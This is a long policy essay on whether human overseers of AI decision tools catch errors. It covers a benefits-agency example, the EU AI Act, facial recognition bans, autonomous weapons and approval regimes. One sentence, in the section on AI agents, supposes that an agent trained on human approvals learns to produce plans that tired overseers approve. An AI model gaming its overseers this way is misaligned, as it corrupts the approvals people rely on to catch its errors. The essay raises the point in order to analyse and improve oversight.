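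The argument depends on how much easier it is to check an answer than to produce one. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that explanations of an AI's output reduce over-reliance when verifying the output is easy relative to solving the task alone. An officer can check a quotation in seconds if the summary gives the page, but cannot check for omissions without reading everything. Even an officer who reads everything may save the time it takes to write the summary, though the saving will probably be much smaller than a vendor's estimate based on a quick glance at the output. The benefits tool is narrow, and a caseworker with the payslips can check a claimant's income without deciding the whole claim again.

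### What else is the overseer there for?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that legislators want overseers to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a person in the loop might play, and many people play more than one. Each role needs its own test, and the last column gives the test questions for the benefits agency.

| Role | Purpose of having a person there | Question for the agency |
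|---|---|---|
| Corrective | To fix factual errors, adapt the output to unusual cases and counter bias | Do caseworkers remove more errors than they add? |
| Resilience | To take over or stop the system when it breaks down | Could they decide claims without the tool? |
| Justificatory | To give reasons for the decision | Can they explain why the tool refused a claim? |
| Dignitary | To treat the person affected with respect | Does anyone listen to the claimant? |
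| Accountability | To answer for the outcome | Do they have enough control to take responsibility fairly? |
| Stand-in | To show that somebody has done something about the risk | None, since being present is enough |
| Friction | To slow the system down | Does the delay prevent any harm? |
| "Warm body" | To preserve a human job | Is the job worth its cost to claimants? |
| Interface | To help people deal with the system | Do claimants find it easier to use? |

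If overseers fail a detection test, the requirement can no longer be justified as a way to correct errors, at least of the kinds tested. If the agency planted only miscalculated incomes, it would still not know how well caseworkers handle claimants whose circumstances the rules did not foresee. The test also does not rule out the requirement's other roles. Caseworkers who miss most individual errors might still notice if a faulty update refused everybody, and the time they take over each claim would limit the damage. That friction is a real benefit, although an automatic cap on daily refusals might provide it more cheaply.

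A caseworker in the justificatory role needs to understand how the system reached its decision, but doesn't need the power to change it. Without that understanding, the caseworker can only invent a plausible reason afterwards. The dignity role is harder to test. On one view, involving a human at all shows respect for the person affected. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version more acceptable, in which the human overseer has to do something useful, such as hearing the claimant's side. That version also fits the benefits agency better, because a claimant who never meets or hears from the caseworker can hardly feel respected by an approval inside the agency's computer system.

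Values other than accuracy can be decisive. Crootof and colleagues suggest that human judges should perhaps keep a central role in sentencing even if an algorithm could predict reoffending better than they can. But this supports having a person decide more than it supports permitting a tool whose errors were the original worry. Someone whose claim the tool wrongly refused still goes without the money, even if they receive a kind and accurate explanation.

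Crootof and colleagues therefore want legislators to specify which role the human should play, because different roles require different powers. They also warn that professionals who want to protect their jobs tend to claim that their role is to correct errors. In the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act, they found that oversight was meant mainly to correct errors, with some concern for dignity, since its stated aim was to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If that is also the best reading of the final Act, an overseer who cannot catch errors fails at the main purpose of oversight under the Act.

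### Repairing the oversight

The most serious alternative to abandoning the requirement is to make it work. When a car fails its brake test, we repair the brakes rather than repeal the law that requires them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which draws on research from law, psychology and computer science, describes effective oversight as depending on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A deployer can often improve all three.

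The best-known remedy is to make overseers record their own decision before they see the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* and Green both cite research in which such techniques reduced over-reliance or improved joint decisions. But in the trial with heart sounds, participants who decided first caught fewer errors than the others. The technique also takes time. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. Because the results are mixed, an agency should try the technique and measure its effects, and a legislator should hesitate to require it.

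Training helps less than one might hope. Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training on cases where the system is known to be wrong, which at least gives overseers practice at spotting errors. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with an AI's help, and also found it difficult to assist them when they had access to output they knew was usually, but not always, correct.

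Organisational changes may matter more. Allegheny County has made agreement the easier choice by requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval when child-welfare screeners override its tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that overseers should also give reasons when they agree, and that managers should check a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. It also suggests that staff should have manageable workloads and face no career penalty for overrides that slow them down.

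The usual remedy for inattentive drivers is to monitor their attention and warn them when it lapses. Autopilot's record is not encouraging so far, since drivers crashed while passing the car's attention checks and the effect of the recall is still unknown.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) offer the most complete set of proposals. They discuss AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks and ask the user to approve some of the steps. They worry mainly that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who spend their days approving an agent's work lose the skills and alertness they need to judge it. If developers then count those approvals as successes when training the next version, the agent may learn to produce plans that tired people approve.

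Their remedies include:

- limiting what an agent may do without approval, so that it asks only when a decision needs human judgement;
- planting known errors in its output, and giving overseers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining;
- making overseers do the underlying work regularly without AI;
- rotating staff and enforcing breaks;
- keeping the job of approving an output away from anyone who benefits from its approval.

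Many of these would suit the benefits agency too. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users may dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance. Tracking how long people spend on each review is also workplace surveillance, and staff may learn to satisfy the measurement by leaving files open longer. Others object that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as it works. Their list draws on decades of research, but several of the ideas are new, and all are meant for developers and employers to test.

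Those who favour repair can also point to industries that have taken the problem seriously. Crootof and colleagues give three American examples of rules that they regard as successful:

- Railways. The rules cover systems that automatically stop a train to prevent an accident. Designers must warn the operator in good time, explain what the system has done and why, place displays close to the controls they relate to, and use no more than seven colours. Companies must write down their assumptions about how people will perform, so that they can later compare them with experience.
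- Nuclear power. In the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, an instrument showed that a valve was closed when it was open, and no instrument showed whether water covered the reactor core. Some applicants for permission to build a reactor now have to submit a control-room design that follows the latest research on human performance. The regulator's design guidelines run to 563 pages.
- Medical devices. For certain devices, manufacturers must test whether the intended users can operate them effectively.

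The comparison with AI has limits, several of which Crootof and colleagues acknowledge. All three industries have expert regulators and can justify heavy costs because failures kill people, and not all of the systems are automated. Crootof and colleagues praise the rules for stating a purpose and serving it in detail, but do not show how much the rules reduced accidents. In the railway example, the automatic system guards against the driver's mistakes, which reverses the usual arrangement. Still, the rule for medical devices shows that a law can require evidence about how people and a machine perform together.

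### AI alone, people alone or both

A repair must be good enough to justify using the tool, which depends on the alternatives. The agency's options are the tool alone, caseworkers alone, and the tool with caseworkers reviewing its output. The table uses figures from the larger test, in which caseworkers caught 30% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrode 2% of its correct decisions. It also includes two hypothetical error rates for caseworkers who decide all 100,000 claims without the tool.

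| Who decides | Wrong decisions if caseworkers alone err in 4% of cases | Wrong decisions if caseworkers alone err in 8% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Tool alone | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tool with caseworkers reviewing | 5,400 | 5,400 |

If caseworkers alone err in 4% of cases, the agency should stop using the tool. Ending the review would prevent 400 errors a year, but going back to caseworkers would prevent 1,400. If they err in 8%, stopping the tool would harm thousands of claimants, so it would be better to let the tool decide and to control it in some other way. The detection test came out the same in both cases, so legislators could not have used it to choose between these remedies.

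A successful repair could bring the number of wrong decisions below every figure in the table. If caseworkers learned to catch 70% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrode only 1% of its correct decisions, 2,450 wrong decisions would remain. If they caught 50% and wrongly overrode 1.5%, 3,925 would remain. This smaller improvement is still a clear gain if caseworkers alone make 8,000 errors, but if they make 4,000, the agency would be paying for both a tool and a review to prevent 75 errors a year.

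The totals don't account for how serious each error is or how long decisions take. Delay matters if caseworkers without the tool would take months to clear the queue. The comparison also becomes harder over time, because an agency that has relied on a tool for several years may have few people left who can decide claims without it. The agency should therefore measure its caseworkers' error rate before it introduces the tool.

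A case from Michigan shows why all three figures matter. The state's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to detect fraud. MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that people often did not check, and if they failed to reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. According to Crootof and colleagues, a later audit found that 93% of the fully automated fraud findings were wrong, as were 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

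The Michigan figures are evidence against simply removing the overseer, although the cases that people reviewed may have differed from the others. Nearly half of the reviewed accusations were false, so the figures are also evidence against permitting the system just because people review its output. Deciding whether the state should have used MIDAS at all would also require knowing how often investigators wrongly accused people without it.

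Some decisions have no single right answer, so accuracy is not the only consideration. Green therefore sorts decisions by how much human discretion they need and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green considers an algorithm trustworthy if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and is open to public scrutiny, with stricter standards for higher-stakes decisions.

| | Low need for discretion | High need for discretion |
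|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide mainly or alone, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides mainly or alone | People decide mainly or alone, with the algorithm involved only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit |

A pension that depends only on age and contributions requires little discretion, so a well-tested tool could decide it. Green adds that too much human involvement in such cases could make the decisions worse. Vaccaro and colleagues likewise found that people lowered performance on average where the AI was better than they were. An emergency payment for a family in unusual hardship requires much more discretion, so Green would keep a human decision-maker by default, even if the tool had tested well.

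However, the table doesn't compare a tool with the people who would otherwise decide, because Green measures trustworthiness against the stakes of the decision. A tool might fall short of a demanding standard and still make far fewer mistakes than the caseworkers, in which case leaving them to decide alone would also harm people. The table therefore works best alongside the three-way comparison.

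### When repair needs a deadline

A car with bad brakes stays off the road until they are fixed, but an agency usually wants to keep using its tool during repairs. If caseworkers alone would err in 4% of cases, each month of delay adds about 117 wrong decisions, so legislators or regulators should set a deadline. If caseworkers alone would err in 8%, the reviewed tool already makes about 217 fewer wrong decisions a month than they would, so there is less urgency and more reason to let the agency experiment.

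Deadlines are also useful because organisations find it hard to give up a system once they depend on it. Relins and Birks cite pressure from money already spent, staff who rely on the technology, and public promises about productivity. They argue that evidence has to be a condition of deployment because evaluation tends to lose out to other priorities once a system is in use. An open-ended promise to improve oversight would face the same pressures.

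A deadline is useful only if the regulator sets a pass mark in advance. In the 4% case, the tool with caseworker review should have to produce fewer than 4,000 wrong decisions a year, and the agency should have to show this by testing caseworkers on errors they have not seen before. Since a proper test can take nearly five months, a one-year deadline would leave time for one serious change and one retest. If the agency fails again, it should lose its permission unless it can justify keeping it on other grounds. A pass should also expire, because skills fade and providers update their systems.

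Some uses should not continue during the repairs, because a single missed error can do irreversible harm. Bainbridge made a similar argument about industrial processes that can fail within seconds, too fast for an operator to work out what is happening. Such processes need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Bainbridge concluded that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

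## When should the use be prohibited?

Bainbridge's advice about dangerous industrial processes can be extended to AI. If a use is too dangerous without a working overseer, and nobody can do the overseer's job, the use should stop. Both conditions have to hold. The benefits agency's caseworkers do not reduce errors, but whether the tool is too dangerous without them depends on what would happen to claimants if the agency switched it off. If caseworkers alone would err in 8% of cases, a ban would raise the number of wrong decisions from 5,400 a year, with the tool and caseworker review, to 8,000.

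Green replies that other things can still change when an algorithm is rejected. The agency could, for instance, hire more caseworkers or ask legislators to simplify the rules that cause most mistakes. That answers the objection only if somebody funds the improvements. A stronger reply is that the number of errors matters less when some of them can't be put right. The agency can repay a claimant it wrongly refused, though perhaps too late to save the tenancy, but a mistaken killing is permanent. The case for prohibition is therefore stronger when the harm is harder to reverse, even where the unaided human is far from perfect.

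### The use, the arrangement or the product

A ban can cover a whole use of AI, the practice of pairing a system with a passive overseer, or one product until its provider fixes it, and each kind of ban needs different evidence.

| What the law bans | What the agency may still do | What would justify the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI tool that decides benefits claims | Have caseworkers decide | Failures with several tools under good conditions, and more harm than caseworkers cause alone, or an objection that accuracy cannot answer |
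| A tool that decides while a caseworker approves | Have caseworkers decide, with software that only finds missing documents | Failures of review in several workplaces and with different interfaces |
| This provider's tool, until it is fixed | Use caseworkers or buy a better tool | One well-run test of this tool at this agency |

Legislators who ban a whole category because of one bad product deprive people of better ones. The agency's test supports only the ban in the last row. If legislators ban the arrangement, the agency might comply by removing the caseworkers and letting the tool decide alone, so the ban has to specify who decides instead.

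### Does the AI Act already contain a ban?

The EU's AI Act may already prohibit some systems because people cannot oversee them. Article 14(1), in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system "effectively", and a provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails the Act's requirements. If no design would let people effectively oversee a certain high-risk system, Article 14 would in effect ban its sale.

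The wording lends this reading some support. Paragraph 1 makes no exception for systems that are useful but hard to oversee. Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, and an overseer who misses nearly every error does not achieve that. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people can be involved in running AI systems, defines an overseer as someone who is prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. A caseworker without the time or information to do that is in the loop but not an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* also judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe.

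But paragraph 1 is about whether the design allows effective oversight, and one agency's staff may oversee a system badly when others could oversee it well. The caseworkers' result is better evidence that the agency has neglected its own duties under Article 26. To show that the provider has breached Article 14, a regulator would need evidence that trained people could not oversee the tool even in good conditions.

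Effective oversight may not require a person to catch individual errors either. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* distinguishes a human in the loop, who takes part in each decision, from a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and intervenes when necessary. It argues that good on-the-loop supervision may protect people better than perfunctory review of every case. An analyst at the agency might notice that refusals of single parents had doubled overnight, and stop the tool. The provider could call that effective oversight even if caseworkers still missed most errors. However, paragraph 4 also says that overseers must be able to reverse the output "in any particular situation", so watching the totals may not be enough.

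Proportionality limits the argument further. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. Paragraph 4 requires providers to enable overseers to understand, interpret and override the system only "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider of a fairly harmless tool can use these terms to justify light oversight, but they require more for a system that could kill someone. Neither term appears in paragraph 1, so a provider could not easily argue that cost made effective oversight unnecessary.

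Still, Article 14 has no rule for cases where no proportionate measure works. If a provider cannot technically build a safeguard into the system, paragraph 3 allows it to specify measures for the deployer to take. The system could then stay on the market, and the agency deploying it would have to deal with the problem.

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. The EU legislators thus responded to doubts about one overseer by adding a second, and then let governments waive that requirement. This is hard to reconcile with a general intention to ban whatever people cannot oversee well.

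*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) calls Article 14 a functional and relatively non-prescriptive standard. Because the standard is functional, a court can ask whether the oversight works. But the standard prescribes little, so the court would have to decide for itself how many missed errors are too many.

The provider is usually the first to judge whether a use should be prohibited. Under the EU AI Act as adopted in 2024, providers of most systems on the Annex III list, including benefits tools, assess their own compliance without an outside body (European Commission, *Article 43*). Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* sets out the procedure, in which the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation. Few companies will conclude that their own product is illegal. The Commission can require outside assessment for these systems,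 and market surveillance authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. But *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that the criteria for compliant oversight are hard to turn into tests. Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, also see problems with enforcing the Act's requirement that overseers be aware of automation bias. They argue that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

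Article 9 offers another possible basis for an implied ban, because it requires the risk that remains after all safeguards to be judged "acceptable". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) examined this test in the draft, and the final Act kept it. The paper reports that when the Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks "as far as possible", with no room for economic considerations, some consultants advised their clients to keep the cost analysis in a separate document. A seller that has to decide whether its own product is too risky to sell may find similar ways around the test.

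So the implied ban probably covers only high-risk systems that no trained person could monitor, correct or stop, such as one that takes irreversible actions faster than anyone can react. One failed test at one agency does not put the benefits tool in that class. The duties for Annex III uses do not apply until December 2027. Until then, Bauer expects contracts, if anything, to determine whether the human fallback is real. The agency could demand a contract that lets it return the tool if its caseworkers cannot reach an agreed detection rate.

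### What Article 5 prohibits

Article 5 contains the AI Act's explicit bans, most of which are unrelated to failed oversight. The bans cover, for example, certain kinds of social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, and most attempts to infer emotions at work or school. These uses would be illegal even with perfect oversight. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) explains that the listed practices violate fundamental rights and EU values "by their inherent nature".

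Under the report, the first review of the list of banned practices, a new ban should be considered only if a practice undermines EU values or rights in a way the list does not cover and other EU law leaves a gap. An overseer's poor detection rate could help show that a practice threatens rights, but it does not justify a ban by itself. Adding a ban also requires new legislation, and most of the member states that discussed the question saw no need for one. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement action in the first year after the existing bans began to apply.

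In one case, human involvement helps exempt a system from a ban. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prohibits predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover a tool that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that the assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Requiring those facts is a safeguard, but the exception does not require that the officer be able to recognise a bad prediction.

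A newer ban comes closer to the argument for prohibition because it prohibits some systems for lacking a safeguard. Since 2 December 2026, providers may not supply systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* explains that the ban also covers systems for which such output is foreseeable and reproducible if the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Legislators could write a similar rule for oversight, banning a benefits tool unless its provider shows that overseers, or some other control, keep errors below a stated level.

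### Bans on police facial recognition

Some American cities have banned their police and other agencies from using facial recognition, starting with San Francisco in 2019. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition Technology Amidst Wave of Government Scrutiny* (2019), the city's ordinance made it unlawful for its agencies to obtain, keep, access or use the technology, or information obtained from it. Private companies could still use it.

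Campaigners for such bans object mainly to surveillance and racial bias. Green, who would ban police facial recognition outright, argues that neither greater accuracy nor better oversight would make it just. Good oversight might even make the technology harder to oppose. But failed oversight weakens the usual defence, that a match is only a lead for officers to investigate. Officers can trust matches too much, as those in London did.

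Some bans on facial recognition were short-lived. KVIA reports that from July 2021 Virginia barred local police from using it unless the state legislature first authorised it. The legislature replaced that ban a year later. New Orleans adopted a ban in 2020 and partly reversed it in July 2022, when the council voted 4–2 to let police use facial recognition to investigate 39 violent crimes with a judge's approval (Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022)). Reuters' *U.S. cities are backing off banning facial recognition as crime rises* (2022) attributed the retreat from bans to rising crime and lobbying by developers.

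The reversals raise the question of who should bear the burden of proof. The ACLU of Louisiana said in *ACLU Louisiana Issues Statement After New Orleans City Council Reverses Surveillance* that the police and the ordinance's sponsors had admitted having no evidence that facial recognition would reduce violence. This is an opponent's account, but if it is right, the police got the technology back without having to show that it worked. Virginia's rule put the burden on those who wanted to use the technology, but required them only to win a vote. Green's rule that agencies must supply the evidence seems fairer, since they and their providers control the data and the test conditions.

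Bans also push some use elsewhere. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) examined 17 bans and reported that police still saw ways to use the technology. In 2024 the Washington Post found officers in cities with bans asking neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others* quotes San Francisco's former district attorney as saying, "Police are using it but not saying they are using it." FindBiometrics' *Police Circumvent FRT Bans by Asking Neighbors for Help* reports that the newspaper found five requests by San Francisco's police since 2019, none of which produced a match, and at least 13 by Austin's since 2020.

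*Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) describes how Project NOLA, a private non-profit, equipped New Orleans with more than 200 facial recognition cameras and sent police live alerts when the system recognised someone on a list. By July 2025 the city council was considering whether to authorise the system.

This displacement is a reason to write bans carefully, but not a strong reason to give them up. Five known searches in about five years are probably far fewer than San Francisco's police would have run with their own system, though others may have gone unrecorded. The city's ordinance also covered information obtained from facial recognition, so the problem looks more like weak enforcement than a gap in the rule. A ban on the benefits agency's tool should likewise cover outputs from any source. Otherwise a caseworker could paste a claim into a general-purpose chatbot and follow its answer.

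According to the ACLU of Wisconsin, Milwaukee's police borrowed facial recognition from other jurisdictions for at least two or three years, although the city had no ban to evade. On 5 February 2026, more than 60 residents came to a meeting of the city's Fire and Police Commission, where commissioners learned that the police had kept using the technology while a policy to control it was still being drafted (Route Fifty's *Public outcry over facial recognition technology leads Milwaukee police to ban it* (2026)). The next day the police chief announced a moratorium. In a statement quoted in WUWM's *How public concern stopped facial recognition technology in Milwaukee* (2026), the department still described the technology as useful but called public trust "far more valuable".

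One commissioner, Bree Spencer, said the community's opposition would be decisive even if the technology were excellent, so no detection rate would answer that objection. Legislators should therefore state their reasons for a ban, because one based on failed oversight should end when the oversight works, but this need not apply if the reason is rights or public consent.

### Weapons and supervised driving

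The International Committee of the Red Cross's position on autonomous weapons is the closest real counterpart to the argument for prohibition. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. In May 2021 the committee recommended that states prohibit those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that target people. For the rest, it recommended limits on the kinds of target and on the duration, area and scale of use, and that humans supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off.

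The laws of war require commanders to judge, before an attack, whether it will distinguish civilians from fighters and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do cannot make that judgement, and somebody watching a screen during the attack cannot make up for its absence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* notes that some scholars doubt whether meaningful human oversight is ethically defensible at all for lethal autonomous weapons.

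Opponents of a ban argue that more precise weapons could spare civilians. A ban also poses a practical difficulty for weapons that must act fast. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2016 count in which more than thirty states had air, rocket and missile defences with autonomous modes under human supervision. If a crew has only seconds to react, its supervision may be close to nominal, yet switching the system off could let a missile through. The Red Cross's proposal handles this better than a ban on every autonomous weapon would, because users can largely foresee the effects of a defence that fires only at incoming missiles within a limited area.

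Carmakers and regulators have faced the same problem with supervised driving. A Level 3 system, unlike a Level 2 one, lets the driver look away from the road until the car asks them to take over. Around 2013 Google gave up on a driver-assistance product for motorways after employees testing it napped, put on make-up and played with their phones. It stopped relying on a passive human overseer and continued developing cars that need no driver.

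Public bodies have mostly proposed restrictions. In 2017, after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida, the US National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers prevent drivers from using Level 2 systems outside the conditions they were designed for and develop better ways to detect inattention. The board investigates accidents but cannot impose rules. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it or the road. Companies can still sell Level 2 systems there, but the driver's attention does not count towards that test. The Act also allows for Level 3 cars, which prompt the driver to take over.

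The present evidence would not justify banning all Level 2 systems. NHTSA has no reliable crash rate for Autopilot, so its investigation does not show whether drivers would crash less without Autopilot. A general ban would also remove competitors' better-designed systems. A regulator could more easily defend suspending one product, or blocking it on roads it was not designed for.

### Suspension with a way back

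For the benefits agency, too, the best response to a failed test, if the test was well run, is to suspend the tool until it passes. But if caseworkers alone would make even more errors, the regulator should usually let the tool keep running and set a deadline for repair, unless some of its errors do irreversible harm.

The American cases are poor models for deciding when a suspended tool may return. Milwaukee's moratorium lasts until the department sets a formal policy (KFIZ's *Police in Wisconsin want to use facial recognition technology but face pushback*), and it could write one without improving anything. New Orleans asked for a judge's approval and a serious crime, but neither shows that an officer can recognise a false match. An order to suspend the benefits tool should:

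- name the tool, its version and the decisions that it may not influence;
- provide enough caseworkers to decide claims in the meantime;
- make the agency recheck past refusals, starting with the types of claim in which the test found most errors;
- set a pass mark for the final error rate, and require the agency to report detections and wrongful overrides separately;
- make the provider and the agency prove that they have met it, and give the regulator a date by which to decide.

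The agency can gather this evidence without putting claimants at risk. Caseworkers decide the real claims while the tool processes copies in the background. A second group of caseworkers, who have not seen the first group's decisions, then reviews the tool's output. One month's claims, about 8,300, would include roughly 415 that the tool gets wrong and 7,900 that it gets right. With that many correct decisions, the agency could measure a wrongful override rate of 2% to within about 0.3 percentage points. The break-even detection rate would then lie between about 32% and 44%, a narrower range than the 19% to 57% from a check of 1,000 correct decisions.

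The same month would also show how often caseworkers err without the tool. Experts would have to establish the right answer for every claim, which is expensive. If they checked only the claims on which the tool and the caseworkers disagree, they would miss the errors that both make.

Reviewers may behave differently when they know their decisions affect nobody. After a pass, the regulator could therefore first let the tool decide a small share of real claims, then repeat the test before allowing the rest. A substantial change to the tool should trigger a new test, much as Article 43 already requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. If the provider and the agency do not produce adequate evidence by the deadline, the suspension should become permanent for that version of the tool.

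## Can approval before use replace the overseer?

After a suspension, the provider and the agency must show that the tool works before the agency may use it again. Under prior approval, a public body requires them to show this before the tool decides its first claim.

Approval before use moves the check from individual decisions to the system as a whole. A caseworker reviews claims one by one, with little time for each. An examiner can spend months on the tool, look at thousands of its decisions together, hire experts and demand the provider's data. But the examiner never sees the claims that arrive after approval, so the evidence for approval has to cover everything the caseworker was there to do.

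| The caseworker's job | What the approving body needs instead |
|---|---|
| Correct wrong decisions | The tool's error rate on a representative sample of claims, with separate figures for wrongful refusals and undue payments |
| Recognise circumstances the rules did not foresee | Results on unusual claims, and proof that the tool passes the ones it cannot handle to a person |
| Counter bias | Error rates for each group of claimants |
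| Notice a breakdown | Continuous monitoring, and a limit at which the tool stops automatically |

A provider can gather most of this before anyone uses the tool. But it can only promise the monitoring in advance, so the approving body has to keep checking after approval.

The body also needs to know how often caseworkers err on their own, because the tool should replace them only if it does better. If it does, the agency can also end a review that adds more errors than it removes.

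### Who has to prove what

Green puts the burden on the agency that wants the tool. In the first stage, the agency writes a report on whether an algorithm should play any part in the decision and how people and the algorithm will work together. Whether to use an algorithm at all depends on whether the use crosses a red line, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Unless the algorithm is to run alone, its developer first runs experiments with laypeople, which are quick and cheap, to find where the collaboration breaks down. The developer and the agency then test practitioners in a laboratory. The agency may use the tool only if the results suggest that it improves decisions and that staff can do the oversight the agency plans. Afterwards, the agency must keep collecting data, for instance on whether staff override the tool more often for one racial group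 than another.

None of the policies Green surveyed in 2022 required such tests before deployment. Green would reverse the default and presume oversight is ineffective until the agency proves otherwise.

In the second stage, the agency publishes its report and waits for approval. For local governments, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to give the council a public report on any surveillance technology they want. The council then approves or rejects the technology after an open meeting. State and federal agencies could follow the procedure they already use for regulations, in which they publish a proposal, take comments and explain how the final version responds to them.

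A council can decide whether residents want the tool, but it is less likely to notice that a check of 1,000 correct decisions is too small to measure wrongful overrides. Someone with statistical training should therefore examine the agency's report before the vote, though Green does not spell out this step.

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, put the burden on the provider instead. They call for a law against using high-risk systems without a licence. To get one, the provider would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. This extends the GDPR principle that whoever controls personal data must be able to demonstrate compliance. They read that principle as a presumption that an automated decision is illegal until the controller justifies it.

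The provider would first audit its system against the criteria and write a justification. A public authority would evaluate that document, grant or refuse the licence, and publish the justification or a summary. Further audits and licence renewals could follow, much as some authorities recheck the eyesight of older drivers.

The licence would cover a purpose as well as a product. Malgieri and Pasquale discuss software that detects signs of Parkinson's disease from how people move a computer mouse. A health care provider could get a licence to use it for early diagnosis, while a company that wanted to discriminate against people with the disease could not. Similarly, a licence to calculate housing support would not let the benefits agency use the same tool to pick out suspected fraudsters.

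The criteria contain no numbers, so an authority would have to set a pass mark for each kind of decision, and most of the argument would be about those marks. The benefits tool, for example, is right in 95% of cases but may still be worse than the caseworkers.

Even so, a licensing requirement is much stricter than the EU's AI Act, under which the provider of a benefits tool assesses its own compliance. Malgieri and Pasquale called the draft Act's approach "timid" and objected that the technical documentation would stay confidential. Before the GDPR, French law was stricter than the Act and required the data protection authority's permission for certain risky processing, including automated decisions about people's social and economic conditions.

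In *Humans Outside the Loop*, Tschider (2024) wants a new American regulator for AI but doubts that one agency could approve every product before sale, because the products differ too much in function, users and risk. Critics already say that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) struggles to understand in detail how the many different medical devices it clears work. Tschider also rejects a general certificate for AI because it would slow innovation and burden start-ups. Sectors that already require approval would keep it, with advice from the new regulator's experts.

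Elsewhere the regulator would write binding rules, investigate complaints and fine offenders. It could audit developers at random or on a schedule based on their products' risk or their profits, though Tschider does not expect it to have the staff for routine audits. Developers would register their systems and keep design documents for at least ten years. They would also run internal review boards, like those that vet medical research, to weigh a system's effects on people. The regulator could review the boards' decisions periodically or after a complaint.

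Tschider, who argues that companies use overseers as liability shields, would let a developer count a human in the loop as a safety measure only if it demonstrated that it had comprehensively designed the system for that person's use. Under this rule, the company behind the benefits tool would have to make it safe enough to run unsupervised or prove that caseworkers can catch its errors.

An internal board has much the same weakness as self-assessment, because the company runs the board that judges its own product. The doubt about one regulator for all AI applies much less to a regulator that covers one kind of product. Benefits tools have a common purpose, and the right answer to a claim is usually in the rules, so a specialist body could learn to examine these tools.

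### An eye test that no doctor reads

The FDA has already let one kind of medical AI work without an overseer. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any medical specialty. The software looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Someone at a primary care clinic photographs the patient's eyes and, without a doctor there reading the images, the software reports whether the disease has progressed beyond its mild stage. If it has, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist; otherwise, the patient comes back for another test in 12 months.

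The evidence came from a study with 900 participants, *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The researchers recruited people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics, and trained the staff who would operate the system. Certified photographers also took more extensive images of the patients' eyes, which a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin graded to establish the correct diagnosis. The researchers decided in advance that the software had to find more than 85% of patients with the disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of those without it (specificity).

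The software detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those who did not. It could get usable images from 96.1% of patients. In the trial, 23.8% of patients had the disease. At that rate, among 1,000 patients with usable images, the software would correctly refer about 208, miss 30 and refer 71 unnecessarily. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the target.

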